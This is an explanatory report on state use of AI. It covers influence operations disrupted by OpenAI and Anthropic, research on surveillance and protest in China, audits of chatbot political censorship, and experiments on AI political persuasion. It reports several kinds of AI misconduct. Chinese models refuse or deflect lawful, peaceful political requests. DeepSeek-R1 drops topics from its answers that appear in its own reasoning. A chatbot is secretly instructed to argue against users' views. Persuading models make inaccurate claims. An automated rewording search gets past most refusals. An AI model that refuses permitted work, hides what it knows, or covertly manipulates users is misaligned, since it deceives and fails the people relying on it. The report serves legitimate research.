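In August 2026 a handful of promotional posts led investigators to a fake institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) identifies it as the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had written none of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation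 That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* offers some outside confirmation that the institute was deceptive, as it had listed the Council's experts without their agreement.

### Refusing one request and granting the next

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two more groups of Chinese users, and its model refused only some of what they asked for. The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), these users asked for short comments insulting Li Ying, an exiled dissident known as "Teacher Li", to post at his team's X account. The model refused to write personal attacks on Li.

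But ChatGPT fulfilled many other requests from the same people, who posed as Americans and had it produce comments and cartoons blaming data centers for high electricity bills. They also used it to extract usernames and tidy worksheets, and asked it for code to log in to accounts on several platforms automatically. The complaints about electricity were harder to recognize as abuse than an insult aimed at a named dissident. They would be legitimate political speech if the person posting them were really an American who pays those bills, and ChatGPT had no reliable way to verify that.

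The second group asked the model to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. Police in Zhangjiakou used nearly the same term, "key persons", for people under active surveillance. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. OpenAI fairly presents this as a limit on the help given, but advice on storage could still help a police force that can already copy posts. The answer counts as compliance under the definition used here, though it was not very useful.

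### How far the operations reached

OpenAI grades many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far a campaign's message spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Ben Nimmo, who designed the scale and published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020, now applies it as a principal investigator at OpenAI.

| Category | How far the message travels | Campaigns OpenAI placed there |
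|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform | Chinese comments on data centers and tariffs, June 2026 |
| 2 | Appears on several platforms without spreading, or spreads on one | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Spreads among real users on several platforms | Burke Institute, August 2026 (low end); Rybar, February 2026 (top end) |
| 4 | Reaches media outside social networks | Iranian articles, October 2026 |
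| 5 | Draws in a politician or celebrity | Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | Brings a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of these |

The news site CyberScoop puts one of the two June campaigns in Category 1 and the other in Category 2, but OpenAI's report puts the activity in Category 1. OpenAI did not rate the campaign against Takaichi. It seems to fit Category 2, because it appeared on several platforms but spread on none.

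The two highest ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. In the Russian case, operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. Because of that reaction, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

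The Russians also ran a research center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they paid real researchers, who published more than 60 articles without knowing who employed them. The operators also targeted domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, so a model that refused every forgery would have removed only a small part of this operation.

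AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft pitches to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. Refusal might therefore have hurt this campaign, but it's hard to see which requests ChatGPT should have refused. The deception was in the false bylines, and many honest journalists also want help with their English.

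The Rybar tweets show that the writing may matter much less than the account that posts it. All of them came from the same prompt. The most successful had over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful had 57 views, from an account with 827. One batch of tweets isn't an experiment, and the wording differed, but the gap is large. Nimmo had made the same point in 2024, when LAist carried his remark that generating content doesn't help an operator who can't put it in front of people credibly.

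The scale works much better for attempts to sway the public than for persecution. A forged warning from an immigration officer is meant for one reader, so it could succeed completely and still score nothing. In another case, OpenAI rated a campaign's public posts at the low end of Category 2 and acknowledged that it had too little evidence to assess the covert part. A single politician's reaction was also enough to raise the Russian operation to Category 5, though nobody has shown that the operation changed a vote in Latin America.

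### Moving to another model

Anthropic has provided the clearest evidence that blocked users move to other AI models. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that a consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the accounts behind all the surveillance operations it found. The Malian government then ran its system on its own computers with other models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that the company had seen users switch to open-source models once its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

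In Mali the ban came after Claude had already helped build the system, so the case is a better example of late enforcement than of refusal at the start. In another case, in June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet operational.

Determined users can also return after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed in 2024. The operation returned to ChatGPT the following year and used other companies' tools to make videos. Lautman cites invoices suggesting that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. A user with both subscriptions can take a request that one model refuses to the other within seconds. Whether "someone else will do it" excuses helping is a separate moral question.

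Still, these users kept returning to American models even though VPNs were a nuisance and free alternatives existed. OpenAI could not determine why the Chinese operators it caught in June had chosen ChatGPT over a Chinese model. Convenience or quality seems the likely reason. If so, losing access would hinder their operations but not end them.

In Anthropic's Chinese cases, Axios reports, officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and then to pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. An intelligence office for religious affairs had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Officials used the model's answers directly in choosing whom to pursue, a link that the leaked Chinese documents do not show. However, Axios does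 not name those people or report what happened to them.

### Which cases the companies publish

Nobody can calculate from these reports how common such requests are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), but that number depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and where they look. The top rating rose from 2 in May 2024, when Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) appeared, to 5 in October 2026, but this is not evidence of a trend. The Category 5 operation owed its reach mainly to a fake email and a sensitive subject in Polish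 history.

The companies also consider their own interests when choosing which cases to publish. OpenAI devoted a whole report to the data center and tariff campaigns, although the campaigns reached almost nobody. It wants to build data centers, and accounts connected to one campaign had spread false claims about OpenAI. As CyberScoop notes, the company is not a neutral party, but it did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to data centers. A company loses little business by exposing users in Russia, China and Iran, because it doesn't sell to them. It would lose far more by exposing a large government customer, so a lack of such cases would not be good evidence that there was no misuse.

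Some of the findings are easier to trust because they embarrass the company that published them. Anthropic, for example, gained nothing commercially by admitting that Claude had helped build Mali's surveillance system. The operators' own boasts are less reliable. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and the figures for China's "cyber special operations" come from the same kind of document, one that a subordinate wrote to impress a superior.

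Outsiders can check the public posts but not the conversations. In October 2026, three researchers from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital repression, analyzed Anthropic's surveillance cases. Every case they discussed came from Anthropic's own report, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They urged AI companies to disclose more, notify the people targeted, improve detection and refusal, and preserve evidence. Notification would mainly help the targets, but it would also produce better evidence, because a dissident can confirm whether a forged letter arrived and whether it worked.

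## Statistical studies of surveillance and of censorship by chatbots

Finding out whether surveillance reduces protest in general requires comparing many places, because company reports and leaked files describe only single operations. A fair comparison is hard because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. The cities with the most surveillance may therefore have the most protests even if the surveillance works.

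### Does surveillance reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for a way around this problem in China. From GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports, they took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. From almost three million government contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of face-recognition software. They then followed each prefecture, the administrative level below a province, quarter by quarter.

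Police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had risen only slightly beforehand, so police seem to have been reacting to unrest, not anticipating it. But something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but gives police little other reason to buy face recognition. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest that these conditions predicted.

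The weather can also be used to test whether the purchases worked. If face recognition deters protesters, conditions that favor unrest should raise unrest less where police own more of the technology. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in conditions for unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. Large stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

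Under average conditions, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference to the amount of unrest, so the result does not mean that there were a quarter fewer protests. The technology seems to have reduced peaks in unrest more than the general level.

The main weakness of the test is that prefectures did not get the software at random. A prefecture that buys a lot of it may also have abler officials or harsher police. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside the security services had a much smaller effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest did not change how strongly a prefecture responded to the weather, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the main result. These checks make the result more credible, but it is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, it misses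 the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

The record of unrest may also be wrong, because it depends on news reports. If police with better surveillance also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a decline that never happened. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This evidence makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

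The contract data also suggest that one company could have achieved little by refusing. Of the 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms in the data, 1,095 had at least one security contract, so police could easily have found another supplier. A firm that turned down a first security contract after local unrest would probably have lost growth as well as the fee. Firms that took one had produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary commercial customers.

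Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier system and asked what governments do with the information they collect. In Xu's theory, a dictator cannot tell the few people who might organize a protest from the many who might join one, because both groups hide their opinions. The government can keep potential joiners at home by providing services that benefit everyone, but this is expensive. Once surveillance identifies the likely organizers, arresting them becomes cheaper. The theory therefore predicts that better surveillance will bring more arrests and worse public services.

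The system was the Golden Shield Project, which the Chinese government began to fund in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly arrests of activists rise from two to five in counties that have just completed the system, and from two to three in counties that do not have it yet. The method subtracts the second increase from the first and attributes the remaining two arrests to the system.

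Xu found that both predictions held. After counties completed the system, they spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods, and the number of political prisoners rose. This suggests that surveillance led to more arrests rather than replacing them with a gentler form of control. It also seems to have harmed people who had never thought of protesting, because their local government had less reason to please them.

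The method assumes that the two groups of counties would have changed in the same way without the system. That assumption fails if the police ministry started with counties where it already planned a crackdown. To address this, Xu accounted for earlier levels of repression and matched counties with similar histories, and the results held up. But these methods can correct only for differences that appear in the data, which would not include a secret plan for a crackdown. The arrests are better evidence than the security spending, because some of that spending may have paid for the system itself.

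Surveillance may work through habit as well as fear of arrest. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that people in China who know the state is watching follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk. If so, an estimate from the first few years after installation could overstate the long-term effect. Language models could offset this weakening, since they can read messages as well as match faces. Xu's data and those of Beraja and colleagues are too old to show by how much.

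### What censors remove

The classic studies of Chinese censorship are by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. For the first, published in 2013, they collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after users wrote them, then checked later to see which had disappeared. Censors left up much criticism, including harsh attacks on the government. They mostly removed posts about events that might bring people together in the street, whether the posts supported or opposed the government.

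This method could not detect posts that a filter had stopped before anyone saw them. In a second study, published in 2014, the three researchers therefore submitted their own posts to many Chinese sites, varying the content at random, and recorded which ones appeared. They also set up a social media site in China to learn what censorship tools a site's owner could use. The experiment supported the earlier finding.

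Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual explanation in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Criticism is useful to rulers because it exposes corrupt officials and failed policies. A call to gather is dangerous because people are more likely to join a protest when they expect others to join.

A later study by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, published in 2017 and relied on by Beraja and colleagues, reported that censors generally leave local unrest alone. That claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that censors remove anything about collective action. The central government may tolerate news of a strike in one town because it reveals a local problem, but act when the protest might spread. Roberts argued in a 2018 book that censorship can also work by making information tiresome to find, because most people give up and the censor does not need to stop the few who persist.

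None of these methods can count the posts that people were too frightened to write. Chatbots are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can ask any question and record the response.

### How chatbots withhold political information

When a chatbot fails to provide a political fact, it may have refused to answer, left the fact out, or never learned it. Only refusal and omission are clearly withholding, and audits differ in how well they distinguish them from a lack of knowledge.

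In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan also worked on the censorship studies, and Xu on the Golden Shield study. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

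Asking in English helped the Chinese models only a little, though it should have helped a lot if they had simply learned from text that censors had already cleaned. The difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, about such subjects as national leaders and published laws, whereas models that were just technically weaker should have done badly on all the questions.

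China's rules requiring providers to restrict such content are the obvious remaining explanation. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one of them tested in a version released before those rules took effect in August 2023. But this is a single model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins may also explain the difference. A model's answers also cannot establish what its developers intended, because the same refusal could result from a regulator's order or from a company lawyer's caution.

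Wrong answers are harder to interpret than refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models in this part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu accept that a model might invent this either because its training data contained almost nothing about Liu or because its developers had trained it to avoid the subject. Their software also counted short answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, so some of the refusals may have reflected a real lack of knowledge.

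A model's reasoning can help show whether it left information out or didn't have it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out first. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed. For 12 topics (1.9 percent), it returned an error or nothing. For another 72 (11.1 percent), the reasoning mentioned the topic, but the answer contained none of its keywords. Many of these topics involved criticism of China's leaders or calls for collective action.

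The researchers also tried 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, and found neither problem. With so few topics, this comparison is weaker than it looks. Even if harmless topics produced off-topic answers as often as sensitive ones, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in a set of 20.

The keyword test is also flawed because the keywords came from the question, which a model can repeat in its reasoning without knowing anything about the subject. A missing keyword therefore shows that the answer avoided the topic, but not that the model knew the facts. To get closer to the facts, Qiu and colleagues gave the reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and had it write the answer. V3's answers used words such as "transparency" and "oversight" more often than R1's, which suggests that R1 had dropped some political content. But they also used "dimension"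 and "core" more often, so part of the difference is probably style.

One audit found that DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the time, and another found 1.9 percent. The audits covered different topics and also defined refusal differently. Pan and Xu counted a short apology as a refusal. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, so an apology that did not name the topic would have gone into their off-topic group. Results also vary by model version, so a figure for one version is a poor guide to the next. Qiu and colleagues note that an earlier audit, which used smaller versions of R1 and similar topics, had found much more censorship.

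Models also decline dangerous requests, so even a clear refusal may not be censorship. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate censorship from refusals made for safety. They removed the dangerous part of each sensitive request by reducing it to its subject, then asked the model only whether it could answer questions about that subject. They counted a refusal as censorship and concluded that most of the seven models they tested censored to some degree. The method cannot detect fluent but slanted answers, which their definition of censorship excludes.

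Models that no Chinese regulator supervises can also give slanted answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Training data may be part of the reason, since the text that developers commonly use contains Chinese government positions. A model can acquire this kind of slant without its developer deciding to censor anything.

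### Changing only the country

Comparisons between Chinese and American models are fragile because the models differ in many ways besides their countries' laws. When Liu and colleagues compared four models from each country, the gap in refusals between the two groups was about 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. With so few models, this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. They got clearer results from an experiment that compared each model with itself.

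They wrote requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful activity. Half asked for help organizing other people, through a petition or a strike for example, and half asked for help researching and writing alone about the same government policy. Some citizens supported the policy and others opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of four models refused.

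| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Organizing others (all settings) | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Working alone (all settings) | 32.6 | 0.5 |

The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution about politics cannot explain the difference, because the political activity was the same.

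Concern for the user's safety might explain some of the difference. Organizing a strike is riskier in Wuhan than in Lyon, and the American models, which have no duty to Beijing, also refused more often when the setting was China. But the gap in refusal rates between China and a foreign democracy was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, so concern for the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

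The Chinese models also followed the pattern that King, Pan and Roberts found in human censorship. Asking for help to organize others raised refusals by 27 points, while opposing the government raised them by 15. Even when the citizen wanted to mobilize people in support of the government, the models refused 54 percent of the time. Organizing a nonpolitical event, such as a book drive for a library, raised refusals by 8 points.

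But the models were stricter than the older studies would predict. They refused 42 percent of the requests from citizens who opposed the government and were working alone, although censors had often left this kind of criticism online. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models could tell criticism from organizing by asking the Chinese models only to classify the same requests. Three of the four classified every request they received and correctly labeled the critical but solitary ones 95 percent of the time, so they could make the distinction even though their refusals did not follow it.

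A company has good reason to make its chatbot refuse too broadly if the state punishes it only for allowing too much. Training against other kinds of harm could also have led chatbots to refuse political requests, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Either way, the government loses information it used to get from the criticism it tolerated, because a complaint that a chatbot declines to write may never reach an official.

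An automated search for new wordings also got around about three quarters of the Chinese models' English refusals on a separate set of political requests. By Roberts's reasoning, a censor could tolerate this, since few ordinary users would try dozens of wordings.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese, organizing others raised refusals by almost the same amount as before, but the gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank to about 20 points. One reason was that the models more often avoided the request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. Such answers made up 23 percent of the political responses in Chinese and 2 percent in English. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore understate how much these models withhold from users writing in Chinese.

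## Experiments on AI persuasion, and what has been observed in elections

Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments in which chatbots argue for a political position, and the chatbots usually moved people toward that position. These experiments are good at measuring how a conversation affects the person who has it. In most of them, though, researchers paid people to take part, and participants could see that the model was trying to persuade them. Such open persuasion falls outside the definition of voter manipulation used here.

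### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for a study that later appeared in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. These figures measure changes in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

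Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Chatbots that argued for the participant's preferred candidate strengthened that preference only slightly, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew a lot about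 both candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

Whether these effects count as large depends on how well campaigns can already persuade people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared two versions of Claude with videos, including real campaign ads, and found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the half of the study that included a video, chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the video. Part of the improvement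 may come from length, since the chatbots in this study typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. The models also outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so they are a poor guide to how a model would compare with a friend or a neighbor at the door.

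### What made the models persuasive, and how false claims came into it

Models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

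The contest with the debaters included a more direct test of whether volume matters. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. This supports the idea that volume matters, although the restriction also changed the pace of the conversation.

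Making more claims often made the models less accurate. In the *Science* study, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Another model judged accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or six or seven claims, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

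The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". In the debater study, though, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

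If a provider had its models decline to fabricate, this would protect listeners from false beliefs, but the models could probably persuade almost as well with true claims. They could also still mislead, because accurate claims can deceive through what they leave out, as Rand told AIhub. Models can also make inaccurate claims without being asked to. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) connects this to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

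In their comparison with campaign ads, Chen and colleagues borrowed the instruction to use information. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

Tailoring arguments to the individual has mattered less than many people feared. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short, structured debates with either a person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two differed. The paper also reported a statistically significant advantage over GPT-4 without the details, but this result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026)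 gives the corrected p-value as 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is unclear from this experiment whether personalization helped.

Larger studies suggest that any benefit from tailoring messages is small. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate it at 0.43 points in the *Science* study, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. A voter database may therefore help a manipulator more in deciding whom to contact than in deciding what to tell them.

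Training helped more. The *Science* study used a second model to choose which of at least 12 possible replies to send, based on which it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised the effect of a small version of the open-weight model Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Someone with modest computing resources could therefore build a persuasive model that no provider can switch off.

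### Whether the effects last, and whether people act on them

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half remained after five weeks in their first experiment on immigration. The debater study had the longest follow-up, with Hackenburg and colleagues contacting participants again 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The models' remaining effect is small, but it makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A campaign seeking votes would still do best to hold its conversations shortly before the election.

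Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it also turn out to be different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to urge 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The models raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

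The versions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying information was very effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already sympathized with the petition. If voting works the same way, a chatbot might help a party more by getting its supporters to the polls than by converting its opponents. But signing a petition takes only a few minutes at a computer, and none of these experiments checked whether anyone voted differently.

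### Persuasion in ordinary use

The best test outside a survey is a field experiment from the summer of 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

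Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40 percent never encountered it. This explains only part of the gap between hidden and open persuasion. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share of users who received the intended argument by about half, but the estimated effect on those users was still only 0.068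 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden argument was also weaker because it was made in passing, typically with 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Users also rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it. A provider that pushed harder would risk losing customers, and outsiders could catch it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time. But the experiment tested only the effect of adding instructions, and only on one issue that few people feel strongly about. A company could also train its model to persuade, and a campaign with its own chatbot would have no customers to lose.

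Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people vote, a campaign persuades 5 percent of them to talk to its chatbot, and 2 percent of those change their vote as a result. The campaign reaches 50,000 people and changes 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percent of the total. If all 1,000 switch from candidate B to candidate A, the gap between the candidates moves by 2,000 votes. That would rarely decide an election, but it sometimes could. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. A laboratory experiment in effect raises the share of people who talk to the chatbot from 5 percent to 100 percent. At that rate, the same chatbot would change 20,000 votes.

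Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they judged that traditional methods were much easier to expand. People see political ads while watching something else, whereas they have to agree to a long conversation, and most don't want to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures from the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterms. About 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent, people asked for advice on how to vote. These small percentages can still include many voters because the total number of conversations is very large, but people who raise politics unprompted tend to have firm opinions already.

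Opponents also respond. If the rival campaign in the invented example reaches another 5 percent with an equally good chatbot, the two effects roughly cancel out. This competition is missing from an experiment in which each participant hears one side just before answering the questions. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that, on average, ordinary campaign contact in American general elections changed almost nobody's choice of candidate.

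Finally, an effect this small is very hard to see in real results. A simple randomized experiment would need about 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point change among the people reached, and about four million in each to have the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point change across the whole electorate. Analysts who find no effect on an election can therefore usually rule out only a large one.

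### Forms of manipulation that the experiments did not test

When persuasion is open, voters can hear an argument, see who is making it and decide whether to agree. Deception, impersonation and turnout suppression take away part of that choice, and the experiments cover some forms of these tactics.

| What the voter faces | Example | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument | A chatbot plainly argues for a candidate or a policy | Average shifts of 1.5 to about 15 points on 100-point scales |
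| Fabrication | A chatbot invents evidence for a policy | No clear gain over ordinary argument |
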